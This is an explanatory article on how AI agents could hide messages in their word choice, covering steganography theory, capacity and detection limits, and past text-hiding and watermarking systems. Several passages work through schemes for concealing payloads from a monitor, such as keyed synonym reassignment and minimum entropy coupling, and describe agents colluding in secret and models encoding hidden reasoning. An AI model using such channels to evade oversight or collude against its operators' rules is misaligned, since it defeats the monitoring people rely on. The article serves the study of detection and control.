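# Hidden Signals in Word Choice Between AI Systems

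## What it means to signal through word choice

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody notices the message. The practice is old. Herodotus tells how the Greeks learned of a Persian king's hostile plans from a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet. Wording alone can also hide a message, because a writer can say most things in more than one way and can assign a meaning to each choice.

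Signaling through word choice has become a question about AI because language models, the systems that produce text, now work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps and write to one another in ordinary English. To find out what the agents are doing, people read those messages or have another model read them. If two agents could also send hidden messages through their choice of words, that reader would miss them despite having a full and accurate record of the visible conversation. Whether this is possible, whether current models do it, and what would stop them are separate questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

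### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who presented it in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two accomplices, usually called Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but the warden, Willie, reads every one. If he finds anything in cipher, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Willie allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept that risk because they cannot coordinate without writing.

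Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* that Simmons used the story to disguise a then-classified problem he wanted academics to work on. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their locations. Each country therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit more than the treaty allowed.

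*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the smallest possible case. The host country holds a key that decrypts every transmission, so it can check that each one contains only the agreed message. The host does not know that two different ciphertexts decrypt to each message. It decrypts the one that arrives, finds the permitted text and correctly concludes that the message hides nothing. The receiver also checks which of the two ciphertexts arrived, and learns one extra bit of information from that.

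When the prisoners are AI agents, Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver, and Willie is the monitor, who may be a person or a model. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this setup. One model sees a secret with four possible values and picks one of four faithful summaries of the same public report. A second model reads the chosen summary and guesses the secret. In a harder variant, the sender is told to keep the secret and writes its own updates, and a monitor checks each update before delivery.

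### One bit in a synonym

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two synonyms can carry one bit. Suppose an agent that schedules repairs has to tell an agent that orders parts when a job begins. It can write "Work will begin on Monday" or "Work will start on Monday". If the two agents have agreed that "begin" means the confidential budget is already spent and "start" means there is money left, the parts agent learns the date from either sentence, but it also learns the state of the budget, which it was not supposed to know.

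The sentence about Monday is the cover text, the ordinary text that carries the hidden message. The state of the budget is the payload. The rule that links the two words to the two states is the shared convention. This term covers anything that lets the receiver, but not the monitor, read the payload, such as a key, a codebook, common training, or a common history.

A monitor that sees only this sentence can't detect the signal. Both versions are true and grammatical, and both are common. To suspect the word "start", the monitor would have to know which word the sender would have used with no payload to send, and the sentence doesn't contain that information. A long run of messages may reveal the signal, because a sender that normally writes "start" nine times in ten will look odd if it suddenly writes it half the time. The next section gives formal results on how much a monitor can learn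 from such statistics.

A choice among four equally good wordings carries two bits, as in the game with four summaries. Ten independent choices between two synonyms, spread over a page or two, can distinguish 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 payloads. Grammar and contractions can carry information too. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which describes a filter for text that agents send out, also tests choices between contractions and full forms, and between active and passive voice. It notes that the steganography literature treats word and grammar choice as the hardest carrier to detect.

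Wartime and postal censors reworded telegrams because the choice of words could carry a hidden message. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story in which a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the receiver replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The two telegrams meant the same thing to anyone outside the arrangement, but the receiver needed the exact word and revealed the arrangement by asking for it.

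### Encryption, jargon and encoded reasoning

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its contents. The difference matters when a visible cipher is enough to cause trouble, as it is for the prisoners. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that encrypted its radio traffic and then found that criminals reacted to nearby encrypted signals without needing to read them. A sender can also use both techniques by encrypting the message first and then hiding the result. Security engineers generally assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. By that standard, a plain synonym code is weak because a monitor that learned the rule could read everything.

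Jargon is different because it is in plain view. Agents that work together long enough may shorten names, drop words or give a term a local meaning. A monitor that meets an unknown abbreviation can at least see that it does not understand something, and can ask. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, describes cooperating agents' drift away from shared language as the benign version of a private convention. However, strange wording is a poor guide to whether text hides a message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that odd text can be a harmless leftover of training rather than a sign of a hidden message, and that text with a hidden message can look entirely normal. They reproduce an oddly worded passage from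 OpenAI's model o3 and say it is unclear which explanation fits.

That passage came from a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model can hide reasoning steps in its phrasing there and read them back later to reach a better answer, which Roger and Greenblatt (2023) call encoded reasoning in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. This closely resembles the prisoners' problem, except that Alice and Bob are the same model. Encoded reasoning takes some of the same skills as sending hidden messages between agents, so experiments on one are relevant to the other. But unlike a model reading its own text, two separate systems have to agree with each other on what the word choices mean, and doing so while being monitored may well be the hardest part.

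### Three ways to collude

Hidden messages matter mostly because of what agents might do with them. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion that uses steganography. Denamganaï draws the distinction slightly differently, based on where the evidence would be. A market with a few AI sellers illustrates this.

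Two sellers might agree openly, by writing to each other that neither will go below a certain price. A monitor that reads the messages has a fair chance of catching this. They might instead use a private channel. In Denamganaï's simulated market, the first letter of one seller's remark tells the other whether to keep its price or lower it, while the remark reads as an ordinary comment on trading. Reading the remark does not help a monitor much, and the best evidence is what the other seller does after receiving it. A third possibility is that the sellers' rewards rise together. Each then has a reason to keep prices up whatever their messages contain, and even if they send none. Motwani and colleagues cite work in which pricing programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, learned to collude with no explicit means of communication.

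Suspiciously high prices are weak evidence of a code, because shared incentives alone could produce them. The absence of a code also does not show that a market is honest. The subject here is only collusion through a private channel hidden in the words, which is a fairly narrow part of what can go wrong between agents.

### What a hidden channel needs

A channel between two agents works only if there is a motive to use it and a shared convention, the sender can encode the message, the receiver can decode it, and the text still serves its ordinary purpose.

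Motwani and colleagues argue that an AI agent can have a motive to collude secretly without scheming. They split the agent's objective into a main goal g, such as profit, and a term h for the conditions attached to it, such as not breaking the rules. If open and secret collusion improve g equally, and h penalises only agents that are caught, secret collusion keeps the gain and avoids the penalty, so it scores higher than honest work. With made-up numbers, if collusion adds 10 and getting caught carries a penalty of 50, honest work scores 0, open collusion −40 and secret collusion 10. Ordinary optimisation of that objective would favour secret collusion, even without any intent to deceive.

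The argument assumes that nobody catches the secret version. If a monitor caught it one time in five, the expected penalty would be 10 and the advantage would disappear. Hiding also takes effort, which the calculation leaves out. The motive comes partly from the monitoring, because agents would have no reason to use a code if open collusion carried no penalty.

The convention is harder to establish than the motive. The sender and receiver have to agree on the possible payloads, how to encode them as text and how to decode them, without discussing it where the monitor could read it. In Dineen and colleagues' game, there are 24 ways to pair four secrets with four summaries, and any of them works perfectly if both agents use it. But if each agent picks a pairing at random, the receiver will be right one time in four on average, the same as if it guessed.

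Two agents could share a code because someone gave them both a key or codebook. Training might give them the same habits, or they might develop a convention from what worked before. They might also settle on what game theorists call a focal point, an option that stands out to both without discussion. For example, "begin" comes before "start" in the alphabet, so each agent might decide that "begin" stands for 0. Two copies of one model seem especially likely to make the same guess, though a monitor built on that model might make it too.

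Encoding and decoding are separate skills, and either can fail without the other. The sender has to find places where it is free to choose its wording and then choose consistently. The receiver has to notice which differences matter. Dineen and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing the receiver's accuracy with the best accuracy possible for a reader who knew exactly how the sender behaves. If a sender writes "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1 but slips one time in ten, a reader who knew this would recover the payload 90% of the time. A receiver that missed the pattern would be right 50% of the time, and one that had the rule backwards would be right only 10% of the time. In the last two cases, the channel fails even though the text contains the information.

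The text also has to remain useful. Roger and Greenblatt require this in their tests because a sender that made its answers worse to hide bits would score badly in training, and training would remove the habit. The payload therefore has to fit within the choices of wording that the task leaves open. An agent that writes weekly reports has far more of these choices than one that fills in a form with fixed entries.

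### Wording and meaning

That freedom is of two kinds. The sender can choose how to state a fact, as in the repair job example, which creates a wording channel, or it can choose which fact to state, which creates a meaning channel. Suppose the repair agent may add one remark to its message, and both the weather and the state of the roads are relevant. If a remark about the weather means that the budget is spent, the payload doesn't depend on any particular word.

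Denamganaï uses an imaginary device, the ideal paraphraser, to separate signals carried by wording from signals carried by meaning. The paraphraser rewrites a message using only its meaning in context, which it preserves, and never sees the payload. This removes any payload carried by wording. When "begin" and "start" mean the same thing in context, for example, the output doesn't depend on which one the sender used. If the sender instead signals by mentioning the weather, the payload survives because the rewritten message still mentions the weather.

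The same point has a mathematical form. Write Y for the payload, Z for the message, M for its meaning, X for the public context and Π(Z) for the paraphrase. I(Y; Z | X) is the number of bits the message reveals about the payload to someone who already knows the context. Then

I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Π(Z) | X) + (what the paraphrase removes),

and the part that survives obeys

I(Y; Π(Z) | X) ≤ H(M | X),

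where H(M | X) measures how uncertain the meaning is once the context is known. If the task leaves the sender eight equally likely things to say, at most three bits per message can get through. If the task fixes the meaning completely, nothing can. Motwani and colleagues had earlier proved the same ceiling. It is only a ceiling: a sender may have plenty to choose from and hide nothing in the choice.

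In real texts, meaning is hard to separate from wording. "Dead" and "deceased" differ in tone, so a paraphraser has to decide whether tone is part of the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt give harder cases. When a model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, its choice of example could carry a hidden message, and a weaker model asked to rewrite the passage may not be able to find another example that works as well. In computer code, the order of two steps may be arbitrary or essential, and only someone who understands the whole program can tell. Motwani and colleagues add that an agent may order its tasks according to events the monitor cannot observe, so the monitor cannot tell whether the order reflects the work or a hidden signal.

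## How much can be hidden, and when it can be detected in principle

In the example of the repair job, the sender always writes the word that stands for its payload, so each choice carries a full bit. A language model may have less control over its choices. It gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate step draws one of the words at random. A model that gives one synonym a higher probability will therefore still write the other some of the time. Even a weak preference can convey a message if the receiver has enough text.

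### Four hundred small choices

Suppose "begin" and "start" are equally common in ordinary text, and the sender leans 55 to 45 towards the word that stands for its bit. A receiver that guesses the bit from a single choice will be right 55% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. The information in one choice is

1 + 0.55 log<sub>2</sub> 0.55 + 0.45 log<sub>2</sub> 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits.

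If the sender makes 400 such choices for the same bit, it will write the favoured word about 220 times, with a standard deviation of about 10. The receiver counts both words and takes the majority. It misreads the bit only if the favoured word comes up fewer than 200 times, two standard deviations below the average, which happens about 2% of the time. With 100 choices the error rate would be about 16%, and with 1,000 it would be under 0.1%.

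With a good error-correcting code, a sender with a long payload could in theory cut the 400 choices per bit to about 140. The channel is slow either way. An agent that makes 20 such choices a day would need 20 days to send one bit by majority vote. If the lean is halved, to 52.5 to 47.5, each choice carries a quarter of the information, and the receiver needs 1,600 choices to recover one bit by majority vote.

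### What the monitor sees in the same text

A monitor can count words too. If it knows that the two synonyms are normally equally common, a split of 220 to 180 will look a little odd, even if it doesn't know which value "begin" stands for.

The sender can remove this clue with a key that reassigns the values at random before every choice, so that "begin" stands for 0 on some occasions and for 1 on others. Only the receiver knows which. For the monitor, the probability of "begin" is then

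½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.5

at every choice, whatever came before. The monitor sees an even split, just as it would if there were no payload, and more text doesn't help it. The receiver can undo the reassignment and still reads the bit from 400 choices.

With such a key, leaning only slightly makes the signal harder for the receiver to read without making the sender any safer. The sender could follow the rule every time, sending a full bit per choice, and the monitor would still see an even split.

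A sender is easier to detect if it never changes which word of a pair stands for which value. Suppose the agents use 40 pairs of synonyms this way, ten times each. The sender will tend to favor one word in each pair, but if the assignments are mixed, these preferences roughly cancel out in any overall count. The monitor can also check each pair separately and test whether the pairs are more uneven than chance would make them. After ten uses of each pair, the excess is only about half a standard deviation, too small to notice. After 100 uses of each pair for the same payload, it is more than four standard deviations. This monitor needs about ten times as much text as the receiver, but it doesn't need the key.

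### Security as a distance between distributions

Christian Cachin gave this idea a general form in 1998, and Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, build on it. Let C(x) be the probability that the sender writes text x when it has nothing to hide, and S(x) the probability that it writes x when it has a payload. The relative entropy between the two is

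D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log [C(x) / S(x)],

added up over all possible texts. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A system is ε-secure if D is less than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

Denamganaï derives a limit from this on how accurate a monitor can be if it sees only the messages. Given pairs of texts, one with a payload and one without, the monitor can pick out the one with the payload at most ½ + √(ε/2) of the time, with ε measured using natural logarithms. The limit is 60% when ε is 0.02 and 51% when ε is 0.0002. Under perfect security it is exactly 50%, even for a more capable monitor, because the payload makes no statistical difference to the text. Any evidence then has to come from elsewhere, such as the receiver's later behavior. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues is based on this idea.

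Small differences add up over many word choices. If the sender has no key and picks one word 55% of the time and the other 45%, and the monitor knows which word it favours, each independent choice adds about 0.005 to the relative entropy. The formula limits the monitor to 55% after one choice and about 66% after ten. After 400 choices, the total is about 2 and the formula no longer sets a limit.

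### Perfect security with uneven choices

Few synonyms are exactly equally common, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that perfect security is still possible for any distribution of ordinary text that both parties know.

A sender that normally writes "start" 90% of the time and "begin" 10% of the time can transmit a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely, without changing those frequencies. At the first choice between the two words, it writes "begin" if the digit is 7 and "start" otherwise, so a monitor still sees "begin" 10% of the time. If the receiver sees "begin", it knows the digit, and if it sees "start", it can rule out 7. On average it learns 0.47 bits, which is all the uncertainty in the word choice. At each later choice, the sender divides the remaining possible digits between the words to match their usual frequencies, until the receiver can be nearly certain of the digit.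 When the digits don't divide exactly, the sender uses a random draw to assign the one left over.

A rule like this is a coupling, a joint distribution of payloads and words that leaves the separate probabilities of both unchanged. The first theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues is that a way of encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Their second is that the most informative of these come from a minimum entropy coupling, the one with the least total uncertainty. The proof is short. If X is the encrypted payload and S the text, the information that gets through is

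I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The length of the payload fixes H(X), and the need to match ordinary text fixes H(S). The sender can only gain by making the joint entropy H(X, S) smaller.

The scheme needs a payload that looks uniformly random, so the sender combines the payload with the shared key, a secret random string, before hiding it. Every value is then equally likely to anyone without the key.

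Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of it while preserving the match to ordinary text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one to hide random 80-bit strings in text from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. The measured difference from GPT-2's ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error. However, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method gets some bits wrong and is slow when the sender considers the model's whole vocabulary at every word.

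A perfectly secure payload can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Wang and Moulin proved this in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* for sources in which each symbol is an independent draw from the same distribution. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) covers sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and comes close to the upper limit, the entropy of the source. The sender needs to know how far back the dependence reaches, but not the probabilities. This is still a demanding assumption for ordinary language, where a word can depend on something many pages earlier.

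### Monitors with limited computing power

Perfect security holds even against a monitor with unlimited computing power, which no real monitor has. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proposed a weaker standard: no monitor with a realistic amount of computation should do noticeably better than chance at detecting a hidden message. The standard still lets the monitor sample ordinary text freely and choose the payloads that the sender has to hide.

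In their scheme, the sender needs only a supply of ordinary texts to pick from. The two parties share the key to a pseudorandom function, which labels every possible text 0 or 1 in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, the sender draws texts until it finds one labeled 1, and sends that one. It might first draw "Work will begin on Monday", which is labeled 0, and then "The job starts on Monday", which is labeled 1. The receiver computes the label and doesn't need to know how likely either sentence was. An error-correcting code handles the occasional bit for which the sender runs out of attempts.

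Hopper and colleagues prove that any monitor able to detect this scheme could tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one with the same success. They conclude that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Ordinary encryption also relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist, so a monitor can't expect to detect hidden messages by having a bit more computing power.

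The proof holds only if the next stretch of text is always uncertain enough that no single version has a probability of one half or more. The sender must also be able to return to the same point and draw again, independently each time. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions, because a person asked for fresh versions of a sentence would probably not produce independent ones. A language model is much better suited to this. The number of draws also limits how much can be hidden, since one bit takes two draws on average, but ten bits in a single text would take about a thousand.

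### The square root law

A sender that does not match ordinary text exactly faces a tighter limit. The amount it can hide safely grows only with the square root of the amount of text, as Ker (2010) sets out in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*.

In the simplest version, the text contains n independent choices and the payload uses m of them. An unused choice is "begin" with probability p and a used one with a different probability q, so the payload shifts the expected count of "begin" by m(q − p). Chance alone moves the count by about √(np(1 − p)). If m grows faster than √n as the text gets longer, the shift becomes much larger than the chance variation, and a monitor that counts words can detect the payload with an error rate approaching zero. If m grows more slowly than √n, the shift becomes too small relative to chance for any detector to do much better than guessing.

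When p is one half, the chance variation is about 50 in 10,000 choices and 500 in a million. With a hundred times as much text, the sender can hide only about ten times as much, so the safe payload per page shrinks as the text gets longer. A calculation using relative entropy shows that the same limit applies to every kind of detector. Each choice adds an amount proportional to (m/n)<sup>2</sup>, so the total over n choices is proportional to m<sup>2</sup>/n, which stays small only if m stays below √n.

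The receiver must know which m choices to read. If the monitor knew too, it could ignore the rest, and the unusual frequencies would stand out. The positions must therefore be secret, and Ker reports that the square root law holds only if the key grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a much shorter key, an accurate detector exists even for payloads that the law would otherwise allow.

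Treating word choices as independent is a poor model of prose. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof of the square root law to sources in which each element depends on the one before. Ker reports that the results of tests on images fit the law. It is less clear whether ordinary English fits it closely, but the basic reason for the law, that evidence accumulates faster than noise, should still apply.

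Even if the sender spreads the payload over many messages, the total that can be hidden grows only with the square root of the number of messages, under mild conditions and as long as the monitor pools its evidence. A monitor that judges each message separately loses this advantage. Pooling is difficult in practice, though, and in 2010 Ker knew of no good general method.

### How far language models meet the assumptions

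By these results, a perfect sender can hide a fixed amount per page indefinitely, while an imperfect one has to hide less and less per page. Which of them an AI agent resembles depends mostly on whether the text distribution is known, whether the agents share a secret, and whether the sender controls how its words are drawn.

The first is unusually realistic for machine-written text. A language model computes the probability of each next word as it writes, whereas nobody can write down the probability of every email a person might send. A program with access to the model can therefore match the model's own output almost exactly, but it can match human writing only as well as the model imitates people. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their work, and add that normal text changes over time and with context.

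The monitor also needs a baseline. Anwar and colleagues argue that building one for a model's chain of thought is circular, because collecting harmless examples requires already knowing which examples contain hidden messages. Reasoning styles also differ between models, so a baseline from one model may not suit another. A monitor could run a second copy of the sender's model on the same prompt and compare the outputs. This would work well against a sender that changes its wording because of a private instruction. But if training has built the code into the model, the copy has it too, and the comparison may show nothing wrong.

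The key is a bigger obstacle for agents that nobody has set up to collude. Perfect security requires a one-time pad, a secret random string that is as long as the payload and used only once. Two copies of one model share their weights, the numbers learned in training, but a monitor with a third copy has those too. Public-key encryption avoids the need for a shared secret, because the sender needs only a key that the receiver can publish. Hopper and colleagues note that their construction works with suitable public-key encryption. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, likewise says that agents do not always need a shared secret key if the channel has enough entropy. The agents still have to agree on a method, and the receiver still needs something the monitor lacks, such as the private key that matches the published one.

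Control over the words may be the hardest of the three. In the experiment with GPT-2, a program outside the model replaced the usual random draw with one that depended on the payload. An agent that simply writes messages has no access to that step and can only change the probabilities. It could in effect choose a synonym by making it almost certain, but it would then have to reproduce the normal frequencies by itself while keeping track of a key.

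Motwani and colleagues list what each kind of hiding requires:

| Kind of hiding | What the agents must share | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an existing text | A set of symbols and rules for encoding and decoding | Nothing beyond applying the rules |
| Hiding from a monitor with limited computing power | The same, plus the sampling temperature and either public keys or a random number generator | Sample from its own output; encrypt or generate pseudorandom numbers |
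| Perfect security | The same symbols and rules, the sampling temperature and a one-time pad | Sample from its own output; work out its own word probabilities; store the pad; approximate a minimum entropy coupling |

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At the lowest setting, the model always chooses the most likely word, so its ordinary text has no randomness in which to hide a payload. A monitor with the same model and prompt could then, in principle, detect any departure from that text.

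To decode a minimum entropy coupling, the receiver has to recompute the probabilities that the sender used. These depend on everything the sender had read, including any private instructions, so two agents with different prompts would get different probabilities. Hopper and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem because the receiver only computes labels, but the sender still has to evaluate a cryptographic function for each candidate sentence. Schroeder de Witt notes that access to tools weakens some of these limits.

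The theory also assumes that the monitor only reads messages. If the monitor rewrites each message before delivery, the receiver no longer sees the sender's exact words, though a payload in the meaning can survive up to the ceiling given earlier.

The proofs show that undetectable channels are possible for a model with suitable software and a key, but not that a model can run one unaided. An agent without those aids is closer to the imperfect sender, and a monitor with a good baseline has a real chance of detecting it over time.

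### When one bit is enough

Security engineers have long treated a low capacity as reassuring. In 1973 Butler Lampson described a service program that handles a customer's confidential data and sends its owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson advised removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing their capacity.

Schroeder de Witt argues that this advice can fail when the sender and receiver are both capable agents. An ordinary program doesn't select which facts it leaks, so a few leaked bits will probably be a useless fragment of the record. A strategic agent can use them to send the one fact that does the most damage, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, which takes a single bit to answer yes or no. A cap on capacity would limit harm only if the sender isn't strategic, if the agents don't share an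 idea of which fact matters, or if the cap is lower than the number of bits needed to send that fact.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it depends heavily on the second condition, because a fact that stands out to both agents may be just as obvious to the person guarding the data. In some settings, though, the agents have little to agree on. For example, the sellers in Denamganaï's market can coordinate their only shared decision with one bit.

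At 400 choices per bit, a seller would signal too slowly to steer a price that changes every hour, but it could still reveal, over a month of routine reports, whether a company is about to be sold.

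## Evidence from text-hiding systems built by people

People have hidden messages in ordinary prose by hand for centuries, and since about 1990 they have written programs to do it. These systems show how far the theory holds in real English, where few words are interchangeable and a clumsy sentence attracts attention. In every case a person designed the code and gave it to both the sender and the receiver. The systems are therefore good evidence of how much information text can hide, but they don't show that two models could settle on a code by themselves.

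### Null ciphers and mimic functions

A null cipher hides its message in certain letters or words, such as the first letter of each word, and the rest of the text is padding. The price signal in Denamganaï's market is a very small null cipher. A sender that uses the first letter of every word can transmit up to log<sub>2</sub> 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per word, more than most later systems. But it has to find sensible sentences whose words begin with the right letters, and the result is usually stilted. A null cipher also has no key, so a censor who thinks to read the first letters can recover the whole message.

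In 1990, Peter Wayner described mimic functions, in which a program writes the text that hides the payload. The program counts how often each letter follows each short string of letters in a sample text. Like a compression program, it gives common letters short codes and rare letters long ones. It then decompresses the payload into text using these codes. Suppose that after "th" the sample has "e" half the time and "a" and "i" a quarter of the time each. The payload bits 0, 10 and 11 then produce "e", "a" and "i" respectively. A random payload produces the three letters in about the same proportions as the sample, and each letter carries 1.5 bits on average.

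The output matches the sample for strings up to a chosen length, so a detector that counts only short strings finds nothing. A detector that counts longer strings can find the difference. The simplest versions also produce gibberish, which any human reader can spot. The codes work in whole bits, which rounds every probability to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. A choice between "start" at 90% and "begin" at 10% would become an even split, which a monitor could notice by counting how often each word appears.

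### Synonym substitution

A program can avoid gibberish by hiding its message in text that a person wrote, swapping a few words for synonyms. Winstein's *Lexical Steganography* describes an early example from 1998, Tyrannosaurus Lex, or T-Lex. It takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and keeps only sets that share no words, so that the receiver can always tell which set a word belongs to. This leaves a small dictionary, and T-Lex hides only about 0.1 bits per sentence. At that rate, one yes-or-no answer takes about ten sentences.

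Other synonym systems hid only slightly more. *A Survey On Semantic Steganography Systems* (2022) describes one that could send about three bits per message, and a far more elaborate system from 2014 managed about two bits per sentence. Capacity is limited because synonyms are interchangeable only in some contexts. For example, "begin" can replace "start" in "start a meeting" but not in "start an engine." A program has to check for this to avoid writing odd sentences, which leaves it fewer words to use.

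CoverTweet, which Wilson, Blunsom and Ker introduced in 2014, hides up to four bits in a tweet. It uses a large database of paraphrases to generate many versions of the tweet, and a keyed function labels each version with a string of bits. A human operator then picks the most fluent version whose label matches the bits to be hidden. The method is similar to that of Hopper and colleagues, except that a person checks the English. Human judges could not tell the altered tweets from genuine ones.

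### Detecting altered tweets

Statistical detectors did better than the judges, but only with many tweets from the same user. The first published attack on a synonym system, *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems* (Taskiran and colleagues, 2006), trained a classifier to recognise sentences that T-Lex had altered. In *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter* (Wilson, Blunsom and Ker, 2015), CoverTweet's own designers attacked both systems using tweets from 1,000 users, training a classifier on some users and testing it on others.

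For single tweets with a one-bit payload, the classifier ranked an altered tweet as more suspicious than a genuine one 51% of the time for CoverTweet with a human operator, 55% for CoverTweet without one, and 67% for T-Lex. Guessing would give 50%. When the classifier pooled 100 tweets from each user, the figure for CoverTweet without an operator rose to 96%. Larger payloads were easier to detect. At four bits per tweet, the classifier made errors on only 21% of the batches of 100, even when a human operator had chosen the wording.

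Ker had proposed pooling evidence in this way in 2007. It worked here, but the conditions favoured the detector. The classifier had trained on tweets altered by the same system, and it had CoverTweet's own paraphrase database. When Wilson and colleagues trained it on the automatic tweets and tested it on those a human had chosen, it became less accurate as the batches grew. A monitor of AI agents would probably also have to detect text that differed from its training data, because it would rarely have labelled examples of the code it was looking for.

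### Letting the payload write the text

Language models removed the need for a table of synonyms. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (Ueoka, Murawaki and Kurohashi, 2021) uses BERT, a model that predicts missing words. The program blanks out about every third suitable word of a human-written text and uses the payload to choose each replacement from the words to which BERT assigns a high probability. This hides 0.2 bits per word, or about four bits in a 20-word sentence. A classifier trained on labelled examples was right only 59% of the time, and readers rated the text 4.3 out of 5, against 4.5 for real text.

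However, a word that fits the context may still change a sentence's meaning. One edit, for example, changed "Geneva University" to "Basel University". An agent whose reports must be correct could not use many of these substitutions.

*Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) describes a program that uses arithmetic coding to select every word GPT-2 writes according to a payload. The program treats the payload as a fraction between 0 and 1 and divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities. If "start" has a probability of 90% and "begin" 10%, "start" gets the range from 0 to 0.9 and "begin" gets the rest. The program writes the word whose range contains the payload, divides that word's range among the words that could come next, and continues until only one payload is possible. A receiver with the same model and opening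 text repeats the divisions to recover the payload. Unlike a mimic function, arithmetic coding doesn't round the probabilities.

Ziegler and colleagues' system hid between one and five bits per word in text generated by GPT-2. When GPT-2's probabilities were left unchanged, the relative entropy between the text with hidden messages and GPT-2's ordinary output was about 0.00000004. But GPT-2's ordinary output did not read well enough to pass as human. Readers found the text as plausible as human writing only when the researchers made GPT-2 favor more probable words, which reduced the hidden data to about one bit per word and moved the text away from GPT-2's normal statistics. The best setting for fooling readers was therefore different from the best setting for fooling a statistical test.

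Ueoka and colleagues also ran their classifier on text from this system, and it was right 82% of the time. But the classifier was distinguishing GPT-2's text from human writing, so it would probably have flagged much of GPT-2's ordinary output as well. Messages between AI agents are all machine-written, so a monitor can't find the ones with hidden signals by detecting machine writing.

Later systems mostly aim to match the model's own distribution exactly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 ways of detecting them. Most of the recent hiding methods work with any large language model, but the survey lists only five detectors that do, and it describes this kind of detection as underexplored.

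### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that identifies text as the output of a particular model. It is the clearest working example of a signal spread over many harmless word choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. Before the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a program uses the previous token and a key to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. It then raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens by an adjustable amount. The division changes at each step, so "begin" is favoured after some words and not after others.

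The setting they used most multiplies the odds of a favoured token by about 7.4. If "begin" and "start" are equally likely and only "begin" is in the favoured half, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the context makes one word 99.9% likely, that word still appears more than 99% of the time when it is in the unfavoured half. Most of the signal therefore comes from places where several words are plausible.

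A key holder can work out which tokens were favoured at each point and count them, without running the model. Unmarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). If the text contains G of them, the test is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

A text with 120 favoured tokens out of 200 gives z = 20/7.07 = 2.83. A text with 440 out of 800 gives z = 40/14.14, which is also 2.83. The second text has half the bias (55% rather than 60%), so it has to be four times as long to give the same evidence, as with the weak preferences in the previous section.

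Unmarked text would reach a score of 2.83 about twice in a thousand tries, which is too often for a public accusation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should pass about three times in 100,000. Text with 60% favoured tokens reaches that threshold in 400 tokens, and text with 55% reaches it in 1,600. Their own watermark was much stronger, with an average of 160 favoured tokens in a 200-token passage, and the test caught 98.4% of the marked passages. Most of the passages it missed had left the model little choice of tokens, such as text it had memorised.

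### The Gemini trial

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), can mark text without changing how often the model uses each word overall. It draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, then uses a key and the last few tokens to score each candidate 0 or 1. It compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the one with the higher score and choosing at random if they tie. It repeats this with new scores for the remaining candidates until one is left.

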